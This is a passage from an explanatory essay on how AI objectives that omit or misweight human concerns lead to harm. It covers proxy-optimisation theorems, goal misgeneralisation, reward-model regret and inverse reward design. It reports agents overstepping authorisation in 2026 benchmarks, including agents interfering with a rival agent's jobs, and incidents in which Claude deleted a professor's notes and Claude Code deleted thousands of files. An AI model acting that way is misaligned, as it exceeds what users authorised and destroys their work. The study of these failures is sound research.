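Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers include revenue and quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being.

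Suppose that every lower bound is 0, that the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, and that the platform starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. If the agent first uses up the spare capacity and then cuts diversity and well-being evenly, the platform passes through these states:

| Stage | Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
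| Spare capacity used up | 3.7, 3.7, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 6.7, 6.7, 2.3, 2.3 | 13.4 | 18 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and true utility rise together for much of the optimisation. Most of the loss comes at the end, when true utility falls by almost 4 points while the proxy gains its last 0.8. Restoring one point each of diversity and well-being would lower the proxy by only 0.14, but the agent has no incentive to do so.

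If the same platform starts at (2, 2, 2, 2) instead, it has a lot of spare capacity. True utility rises from 8 to about 17.6 as revenue and quality grow, then falls to 14.1 as the agent removes the remaining diversity and well-being. The final state is the same as before, but this time utility ends much higher than it started.

### When is the result worse than doing nothing?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. The condition is that, ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least u is compact for every u. Compact here means closed and bounded, so any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or worth less than u. They show that this tends to hold when increasing each attribute brings less and less value for the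 resources it uses.

The theorem states that compactness holds if and only if the following condition is true. For any utility level u, any continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, and any omitted attribute, if that attribute's lower bound is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually drives true utility down to u or below.

In an example from Neth, an agent chooses levels of happiness x and beauty y, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. If beauty can't go below 0, the agent sets beauty to 0, and happiness and true utility are both about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, the agent lowers it that far, which raises happiness by only 0.07, to 4.32, and reduces true utility to about −95.7.

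The recommendation example can't go this wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions, but they also assume that raising any attribute always uses more of the resource. Because the example squares the attributes, that is true only when they are above zero. Lowering diversity to −5 would use as much capacity as raising it to 5, so the agent stops at 0 however low the bound is.

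Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if some lower bound were low enough. In his example, compactness holds whether the world starts at (2, 2) or (3, 3). With both lower bounds at 0, optimising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2), but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3).

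Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any lower limit on true utility. Suppose true utility never drops below −10. Then the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least −10 includes states with ever lower levels of beauty, so it is unbounded and the condition fails. But people could still lose a great deal to a bad proxy. Neth shows this by mapping the utilities in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The best state and the proxy's final state stay the same, but compactness no longer holds.

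He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. The first theorem implies that, under this condition, an agent that optimises the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stricter, requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than today. When this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

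These conditions explain the difference between the platform's two starting points. The best possible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), so Minimal Balance holds for both. With diversity at 0, the platform's highest possible true utility is 17.3, reached by setting the other three attributes to about 5.8. Actual Balance holds when the platform starts from 18, which is above 17.3, and optimisation ends in a loss. It fails when the platform starts from 8, and optimisation ends in a gain. A loss can also occur without Actual Balance. If the platform starts at (4, 4, 4, 4), its true utility is 16, which is below 17.3, but the agent still reduces it to 14.1.

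Neth's conditions also require less measurement. Compactness depends on a numerical scale for utility, but Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete. This helps with concerns nobody has measured, since people may be sure that losing all their privacy would be worse than the present without being able to put a number on either. Like the theorems, though, the conditions describe where optimisation ends, not how long it takes. If people change the objective in time, the loss may never happen.

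### What the present already supplies

Background conditions seem the human concerns most likely to meet Actual Balance, though this is an inference from Neth's condition, and he doesn't address the question. People already have these conditions, usually well above the minimum, and would badly miss many of them. An agent running a city to shorten journeys and reduce crime might do both for years by tracking more and more of what residents do, and many residents might be glad of it. But if nobody could go anywhere unrecognised, the city could easily be worse than it was at the start, even with shorter journeys and less crime.

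By contrast, a benefit that nobody has yet is already at its minimum. Nobody has a pill that safely replaces sleep, so an agent can't take it away. Leaving the pill out of the objective may mean that nobody develops it, which is a missed gain. Other unprecedented options threaten something people already have. The household assistant that keeps a perfect forty-year record would end ordinary forgetting, a background condition that families rely on.

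The second half of Actual Balance is harder to establish. City-dwellers lost their dark night skies almost entirely to street lighting, but few would go back, even if they miss the stars. For them, some states with almost no dark sky are better than the past. People's circumstances also differ. Someone who lives beside a polluted river and has no reliable electricity may be closer to (2, 2, 2, 2) than to (3, 3, 6, 6), and could gain from a crude objective that would harm a wealthier neighbour.

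Neth connects Actual Balance with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why it is there. The comparison is imperfect because nobody put background conditions there for a reason. The reason for caution is that people have built their habits and institutions around these conditions, often without anyone working out how much depends on them.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

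A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every such attribute and differ from true utility only in these rates. They asked when such a proxy could guarantee a bad outcome, however the agent optimises it.

The answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where an agent can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy of this kind can reliably bring human value down to a given level exactly when some state on the frontier has that value or less. For any state on the frontier, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and peaks only there. The researchers imagine a restaurant agent trained to increase both the number of meals it serves and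 customer satisfaction. At one end of its frontier, the number of meals is as high as possible and satisfaction is zero, and some proxy that rewards both will lead the agent there.

On the recommendation platform, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a true utility of 10. So a proxy that includes all four attributes can do worse than the one that ignored diversity and well-being, which ended at 14.1. The damage from a wrong exchange rate depends on the size of the error. If the proxy weights revenue three times as heavily as each of the others, the platform ends at 17.3, not far below the best possible 20. A factor of ten gives 12.8 and a factor of a hundred gives 10.3. It therefore matters when feedback leaves a weight unidentified, or shows only that it is probably above some value.

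Cross and colleagues assume that the set of possible states is bounded and that both true utility and the proxy are continuous and rise with every attribute. Their guarantee applies in the limit of unbounded optimising power. They show that catastrophic proxies exist, but do not show that training is likely to produce one. Such a proxy can lead to the worst state only if the set of possible states also has an odd shape, which they call "possible, but not terribly natural". This can't happen on the platform because the worst state is (0, 0, 0, 0), and optimising any proxy that rises with all four attributes leads away from it.

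They also give an example in which the agent's values match people's in most states. The agent controls two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The agent has the same values for the first three but gives the collision a value of 1, so a strong optimiser will choose the collision. A real training process might be very unlikely to produce this mistake, but the example shows that an agent can agree with people about three-quarters of the possible states and still pick the worst one when it searches for the maximum.

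### The case of boredom

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, used the human desire for variety to argue that one omission could ruin the future. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find a single highly optimised experience and replay it forever. Another of his examples was a mind that pursues the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He thought that there was more than one value, though not every value, whose omission alone would be fatal.

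How values combine determines whether one omission can destroy everything. If the recommendation platform's proxy left out only diversity, true utility would end at 17.3 out of 20, a loss of about 13%. If true utility were instead the product of the four attributes, the best state would be worth 625, and optimising a proxy that added up the three attributes other than diversity would bring true utility to 0. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if values combine more like a product than a sum, at least for the values he names.

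This is open to dispute in the case of variety. Many people would find a future of one endlessly repeated moment worthless, but others might think a wonderful experience is still worth something the millionth time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) saw no reason not to choose endless bliss once our other obligations were met. Another pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and suggested that Yudkowsky was describing his own kind of boredom.

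Another objection is that developers needn't worry about leaving boredom out, because any capable agent would acquire it. An agent that always repeats its first success will miss better options, so a tendency to try new things is useful for almost any goal. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) write that every adaptive organism faces this choice between known benefits and new possibilities.

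Yudkowsky accepts that exploring is useful but denies that its usefulness would produce anything like human boredom. An efficient agent explores only while it expects to learn enough to be worth the effort, so it explores less as searching becomes less useful and repeats the best method it has found. Someone with a thousand evenings in a city who wanted only the best possible dinner each night might try thirty restaurants and then eat at the best one 970 times. People want a steady supply of new experiences for their own sake, even when they don't expect them to be better. Geana and colleagues give this some support, suggesting that seeking information is so important for learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, apart from any immediate reward.

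An agent explores to further its own objective, which needn't bring any variety to the people it serves. This is true even if it explores for a very long time, as a capable agent might in a large and changing world, since exploration tapers off only when there is little left to find. A music service could run thousands of experiments to find the song that keeps a listener on the app longest, then bore the listener by playing that song every morning.

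### When an omission does no harm

An omitted concern is safe if the agent has nothing to gain from sacrificing it. A navigation app that doesn't account for the driver's taste in music can't shorten a route by changing the radio station. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that every attribute uses some of the shared resource.

Even when features trade off against each other, optimising a proxy that omits one sometimes gives the outcome people would want. In an example from Neth, two features can add up to at most 5, and the second is worth twice as much as the first. Optimising a proxy that counts only the second sets it to 5 and the first to 0. People would choose the same outcome, because they gain more from the second feature than they lose from the first.

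An objective can also protect a concern indirectly, by tracking something correlated with it. People who walk more tend to be healthier, so an app that counts only steps will often improve health. This works only if the correlation holds when the agent tries to raise the count. If an employer pays staff by the step, someone may well attach the counter to a dog, which raises the count without improving that person's health. Neth notes that correlations often disappear when an agent optimises for one of the correlated things. The first theorem helps explain why, because an agent that optimises the correlate will give up anything that competes with it for resources, including what people wanted.

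Finally, weak optimisation may stop before it does much damage. On the platform that started at 18, true utility peaked when the proxy reached 10 of a possible 14.1, and stayed above 18 until the proxy passed 13.4. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would do little harm because it would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted.

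They also prove that weak optimisation can be useful. However tight the limit on how much information about people's preferences a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its original behaviour. The proof assumes that some equally promising ways of starting out would turn out better than others. The improvement may be small, and the proof doesn't show how much optimisation pressure to apply.

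Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks that arguments about fragile values give too much attention to the strongest kind of optimiser. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he grants that if a system optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he denies that developers need to build such systems. He would prefer AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, for instance by deceiving people or seizing power. Such a system could be safe despite many errors in its view of the ideal future, because its safety would depend mainly on how it judges its own actions. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

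Carlsmith acknowledges serious difficulties. A system with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid, and its refusals have to hold in situations it didn't encounter in training. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motivations to turn down chances to take power, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that it could work.

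If he is right, an omitted concern is much less likely to make people lose everything, because they keep the power to notice a loss and correct it. But the laptop owner could still lose the thesis to an agent that refuses to go rogue. The agent can follow the instruction to free up space, accept every correction and never deceive anyone, and still delete the only copy because its objective didn't penalise that.

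## Why the omission stays hidden until conditions change

Suppose a developer fears that an agent might delete someone's only copy of a thesis, and tests for this before release on office computers that back up every file to a server overnight. One agent has learned to free space without permanently losing files, and another has learned only to free space. Neither can permanently lose a file on these machines, so the two objectives give every clean-up the same score, and both agents make the same choices and pass the same tests.

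Developers usually hold some examples back from training and test on those. This catches a system that has memorised its training examples, but it can't separate these two agents, because the held-back computers come from the same offices as the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained on photographs of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand, and testing it on more photographs of cows in meadows won't reveal the problem. They point out that the guarantees of classical learning theory have the same limit, because they cover only new examples from the same source, scored in the same way.

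A few unusual computers in the sample don't help much either. If one office computer in 10,000 has dropped off the nightly backup, a test on 1,000 computers has about a 10% chance of including one. The developer would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, a single failure would lower the pass rate from 100% to 99.997%, which is easy to dismiss as a glitch. If every office computer has a backup, testing more of them won't reveal the omission.

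The difference between the two agents doesn't affect what they do until one of them encounters the student's laptop. A robot trained only on grass and dirt is in a similar position when it first reaches lava.

### How a small average error can hide a large loss

In practice, a developer rarely has two complete objectives to compare. Usually the developer has a reward model whose predictions are slightly wrong on average, and wants to know whether it is accurate enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model's average error on the data with the regret of the policy that results from optimising it. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

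A reward model can have a low average error and still produce a policy with high regret. Suppose a clean-up is either careful, with a true value of 0.9, or destructive, with a true value of 0, and one in 10,000 clean-ups in the data is destructive. A reward model scores the careful ones correctly but gives the destructive ones a 1. Its average error is 0.0001, which would look excellent in a report. But a policy that maximises the model's score chooses the destructive clean-up every time, and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

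To rule this out through the average alone, the developer would need an error below 0.00009, because rating destructive clean-ups as highly as careful ones adds only that much to the average. If destructive clean-ups were ten times rarer in the data, the error would have to be ten times smaller. Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve it and still produce a policy with high regret.

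They also showed that similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model. The formula given earlier for the trained system multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with β times the output's reward. If the starting model produces a destructive clean-up once in 10,000 attempts, the false advantage of 0.1 raises this to about 1.5% when β is 50 and to half of all clean-ups when β is about 92. The penalty therefore provides some safety, but how much depends on the size of an error the developer hasn't noticed.

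These worst-case results show that a low average error is compatible with a disaster, but not how often training produces one. A reward model built on a language model trained on text about lost dissertations might well give a low score to a destructive clean-up after training on one example, or none, but the developer can't tell from the average error whether it would.

### The coin at the end of the level

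A correct reward doesn't remove the problem, as a well-known video game experiment showed. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles, and the only reward is for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place.

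The agents still jumped over the obstacles competently, but they headed for the end of the level and often ran past the coin. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to the second goal. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation. The agents kept their skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an agent that had lost its skill might have fallen into the first pit on an unfamiliar level.

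In another of the games, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking one up always helped. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

A concern can be missing from the reward model or from what the agent learns. In the laptop example, the reward model gives lost files no effective weight. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the agent failed to learn it because nothing in training distinguished it from a simpler rule. A developer who fixed the laptop reward model could still end up with an agent that had learned to free space by training on machines with backups.

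The failure became less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. This fix is easy for anyone who already suspects that the coin's position matters. The agents were small networks that learned from the game alone, with no general knowledge about what coins are for. A language model asked to fetch a coin would be much better at inferring what the player wants, so CoinRun is better evidence that this kind of failure exists than of how often it occurs in modern systems.

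### Where new conditions come from

Sometimes conditions change around a system that stays the same. For example, a company cancels its backup service to save money, and an agent that has cleared disks safely for two years begins to destroy files permanently. The people who cancelled the service may not know that the agent exists.

Conditions also change when a system gains new abilities. If a chatbot can only suggest which files to delete, the owner takes the last step and will notice if their thesis is on the list. Once the chatbot can delete files itself, that check is gone. Skalse and colleagues' result applies here, since even unlimited comparisons do not constrain the reward for actions that were impossible when people made the comparisons.

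An option can be new in practice even if the system always had permission to use it. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two copies of the same model work on a shared software platform. Each had a written assignment to prepare its own release before a deadline, and they competed for the same machines. The platform also let each agent cancel the other's jobs, though neither had been assigned to do so. Kanchi varied whether the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain by interfering.

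When the list of options left out interference, three models interfered in none of 624 episodes, although the tool was available throughout. When the list included it and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 20 of 52 episodes, GLM-5 in 6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in 3. Stating the gain as well raised these counts to 52, 18 and 48. GLM-5 often returned no text in some of the conditions that didn't list interference, so a few of its zeros may mean little. The other two models would have passed hundreds of tests that left interference off the list, even though they interfered when it was listed and the agents were competing.

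The last source of new conditions is the system's own search. Suppose a model drafts a destructive clean-up once in 10,000 attempts, and a faulty reward model ranks that draft above all the others. If the agent carries out its first draft, it will destroy files on one request in 10,000. If it writes 100 drafts and carries out the highest-scoring one, the rate rises to about one in 100. With 10,000 drafts, it is 63%. The laptops and the agent's permissions are the same in each case. Raters who saw one draft per request would hardly ever have seen the plan that a search over 10,000 drafts selects more often than not.

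These changes often happen together, but a developer can prepare for some more easily than others. Whoever gives an agent a new tool knows when the change will happen and can retest the agent first. As the system's search finds new plans, developers can send the ones it now selects back to raters, as many do in repeated rounds of training, though this helps only with harms that raters can see. Changes in the world are the hardest to plan for because they may come without notice.

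### How often recent agents overstep

In 2026, several groups measured how well agents keep to limits that users leave unsaid. Their tests put agents in situations where the obvious way to do a task violates such a limit. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, described earlier, the best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The meaning of that score depends on how the researchers made the scenarios.

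The researchers began with 303 iPhone actions and a set of invented users. A language model wrote a scenario, and a leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, for example by adding a step that had to come before another. This repeated until an attempt failed or the rounds ran out. After the expert review described earlier, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one passed it completely.

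In one of the resulting scenarios, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one ear each, to listen to a podcast. Connecting them is easy, but each person will hear only half of a stereo recording unless the agent switches to mono. Switching pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. The phone's balance is also set far to one side, and an agent that does everything except centre it fails the scenario.

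Because of this all-or-nothing rule, GPT-5.2-pro failed more than half of the scenarios while meeting 72.7% of the individual requirements in an average one. The filter, which discards everything all the leading models can do, matters even more. If agents handle 950 of 1,000 everyday requests without trouble, the test will consist of scenarios like the other 50, and a score of 48% on it is compatible with a success rate of well over 90% in daily use. The score is more useful for comparing models, although the filter puts the models the researchers used to apply it at a disadvantage.

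Those comparisons don't show steady progress. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Extra thinking time improved two models by about 1.5 points and left the others unchanged or slightly worse. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter read through 156 partly successful attempts and found a pattern of agents acting without looking around first, such as never opening the calendar that would have revealed a conflict.

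*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower sort of unstated constraint, the limits of what a user has authorised. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account. Every task could be completed within the user's authorisation, but the software didn't stop agents from exceeding it.

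Four models from 2026 ran in three agent programs, each with low and high reasoning effort. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning effort made practically no difference on average, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised step, so completion was no sign of good behaviour either.

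In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an everyday pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers have trained models specifically to resist planted instructions, but nobody labels a tempting shortcut as a threat.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the effort setting and the type of task. But an agent that stops to ask may already have noticed the limit, so making every agent ask more questions might reduce overstepping by less than this gap. In these tests, a language model played the user, and it always replied and never showed annoyance.

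Like the phone scenarios, these tasks are harder than average, because each is based on a case in which an agent went wrong. The count could also be too low, since Zhang and colleagues looked only for violations they had listed in advance. One run in five is therefore a fair estimate for situations that resemble known failures, and nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary use.

A still harsher test produced higher rates. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks in which a tempting shortcut crosses a line that professional norms or workplace rules imply. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs but could improve the draft by searching a manager's mailbox. The researchers generally accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Two of the 13 models they later tested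 made those trial runs. The researchers describe the result as a stress test.

Models that completed more than 90% of the tasks broke a rule in 43% to 61% of runs. Agents could usually have avoided this, because 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without any violation. However, when people checked 20 tasks, they found a workable way to stay within the rules in only 70% of them, so a minority of the violations may have been hard to avoid.

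Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overstepped more. Much of this seems to come from the weakest models, which do too little to overstep often. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. Among the capable models, the largest one had the lowest rate of overstepping. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and overstepping in a set of models, most of which completed about 95% of their tasks. So a model probably needs a certain competence before it can overstep often, and beyond that point its training may matter more than its ability.

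Newer models give some support to that view. In Kanchi's competitive set-up, earlier models interfered with the other agent in about nine out of ten episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100, even though holding back was likely to put them at a disadvantage. They mostly explained their refusal by citing the harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their assignment. This is a large improvement on one kind of temptation, though a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no failures in 100 episodes. The case is also easier than a tacit concern, because each agent had a written record of which work was its own. None of the other tests included these two models.

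### A year of lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes, then went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of the notes, along with the syllabus for the course he was teaching. According to a report on the Chinese news site Sina, *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude had found a wrong page reference but had failed to correct the notes.

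Claude told Baude about the deletion before he noticed it. It listed what was missing, said it had not yet tried to repair the damage, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. He got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) quotes Claude as blaming its own "carelessness".

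The request had an obvious unstated constraint. People who ask for new page numbers don't think to add that the notes should still exist afterwards, though Baude could have said so at once if Claude had asked. But the incident doesn't fit the account of omitted concerns very well, because in that account an agent sacrifices something to raise its score. Deleting a syllabus doesn't help to update the page numbers in a set of old notes. Claude also reported the loss and offered to undo it, which an agent that put no weight on the files would have had little reason to do.

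Carelessness is the more natural explanation, although Claude's use of the word is weak evidence for it. A language model can write a fitting apology without understanding what went wrong, and it may have learned to apologise for lost files more thoroughly than it learned to check before deleting them. The distinction matters because, if the agent is careless, a backup and a confirmation step before each deletion would solve most of the problem, whereas an agent that gives the files no effective weight may treat the confirmation step as one more obstacle to a higher score.

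The benchmarks leave the same ambiguity. An agent that never opened the calendar may have been willing to respect whatever was in it. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action was directly harmful. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents had been weighing the harm carefully, the gap should have been wider. But they might equally have failed to notice, in either version, that the action was unauthorised.

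All these measurements also concern constraints that somebody could write down in advance. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter needed experts to agree on each hidden requirement, and Zhang and colleagues needed a documented complaint. No one can build such a test for a background condition that nobody has thought of, or for people's reaction to an option they have never had. Failures on the easier constraints give some reason to expect failures on these harder concerns, but an agent could learn to check every calendar and still not know what people in a city would miss if strangers knew their names.

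### Correction after the event

Baude's loss lasted only until the files were restored, and he publicised it as a warning to others. A developer can turn a case like this into training data, for instance by asking raters to compare an agent that renumbers the pages and leaves everything else alone with one that deletes the syllabus. This comparison tests a feature that earlier ones may never have varied. Many tacit concerns are first recorded this way, when something threatens them and people's objections become feedback.

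The process works less well when the damage is permanent. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a developer who told the agent Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of his eleven jobs went smoothly. The last involved a test copy with 614 folders that were actually pointers to his working files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. It also deleted the version history that Git, a version-tracking system, needed to restore them.

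The account comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since been removed. He had stated the constraint, so it was not tacit, but the case still shows how little ten successful jobs can reveal about an eleventh with a different folder structure. The mistake destroyed both the files and one means of recovering them, so if he had no other backup, he learned of the problem too late to save his work.

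After such a loss, Anthropic could add a test with pointer folders to make the next developer's files safer. But this takes time, and an agent can affect many people before the first correction reaches them. If it cleans up 100,000 laptops in the same week and one in 10,000 has no backup, about ten people will have permanently lost files before anyone has dealt with the first complaint.

After some losses, there is nothing similar left to protect. A city has only one set of streets, and if cameras recognise residents wherever they go, people may not object until the cameras have become too useful to remove. Children who grow up there may not object at all, since they have never known anything else. Their feedback would contain no complaints, and a developer could easily mistake that for evidence that nobody minded.

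## Inferring unstated concerns from context and from the state of the world

Two methods developed at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s aim to help AI systems infer concerns that nobody has stated, as a guest can usually tell without hearing any house rules that the piano stool isn't for standing on. An agent with this ability could avoid some losses before anyone complains of them. One method uses the circumstances in which a developer wrote an objective, and the other uses what people have already done to their surroundings.

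### The objective as evidence

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She gives each kind of terrain a weight, tests the robot on a few maps and is happy with its routes. An ordinary robot treats her weights as a complete definition of what she wants, even on terrain she never thought about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot instead treat them as evidence of what she wants. Her weights probably work well on the maps she had in mind, but they may mean little elsewhere. The researchers compare this to how a listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

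The method needs a model of how Alice chooses. Write w̃ for the weights she wrote, w* for the weights that capture what she wants, and M̃ for the maps she tested on. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the routes that a robot following w̃ takes on those maps, such as 12 squares of dirt and one of grass. The observation model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

Alice is more likely to write an objective if the routes it produces on her maps score well by her true weights. β measures how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any candidate w is the true one:

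P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] · P(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w, before the robot reads the objective. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every objective Alice could have written. A candidate w therefore gains probability if the objective she wrote performs well under w compared with the alternatives.

Suppose the robot now meets lava. None of Alice's maps had any, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and it would have been zero for any other objective too. Lava's weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z̃(w), much as the weight on surviving files dropped out of the Bradley–Terry formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior on lava's weight is the same as the prior. A reward model with a penalty on large weights would give lava a weight of 0, but inverse reward design keeps the prior's full range of values, which describes the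 developer's knowledge more accurately.

### Why uncertainty isn't enough

Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point. The straight route to the target takes 10 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes 14. The prior spreads lava's weight evenly between −10 and 10, so its average weight is 0. The average score is then −10 for the straight route and −14 for the detour, so a robot that maximises its average score walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average score is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty.

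Their robot instead draws a set of possible weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case score. The straight route could score about −20, so the robot takes the detour. If the detour took 25 steps, the robot would cross the lava. How much reward the robot will give up to avoid something new depends on the width of the prior, and Alice's objective contains no information about how wide the prior should be.

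To plan for the worst case, the robot also needs a reference point to compare its options against. If the reference point is one of those options, that option appears to carry no risk, and the robot may choose it for that reason alone. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average features of the training routes worked best. With that reference point, the robot fell back on routes like the ones Alice had seen. The researchers attribute this result to the similarity between their training and test maps, which usually left a familiar route open. An agent cleaning up a laptop may have no familiar option if every useful clean-up touches files without a backup.

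Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, because both are new and either might be terrible. For an unprecedented option such as the pill that replaces sleep, the method would tend to keep life as it is, whether or not people would want the pill.

### Four tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that took its objective literally with one that used the posterior and planned for the worst case, and counted the share of runs that touched lava. There were four conditions:

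1. The robot had a marker for each terrain, including lava, but lava's weight had never affected a route in training.
2. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On lava, one sensor read "grass" and the other read "target".
3. The robot had no marker for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, with a pattern that depended on the terrain. The researchers set the objective by linear regression on 1,000 examples, valuing the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2.
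4. The robot received the same kind of numbers, but a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The objective gave the labels those same three values.

In the first two conditions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. The pattern was much the same in the third, and the fourth was much harder for both robots. The rates appear in a bar chart without exact figures, on a scale that runs to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the others.

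The third condition is the most encouraging for modern systems, because its objective is a small reward model trained on examples by a developer who forgot about lava. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers fit the examples about equally well, and some give lava a very low score. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore avoids lava, even though it has no concept of it.

The fourth condition shows that a system can easily lose this protection. The classifier had to give every lava square a label, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one as the target, and the literal robot would head for it. The inferring robot also did worse, because it had to reconstruct a simple objective from routes planned with the classifier's labels.

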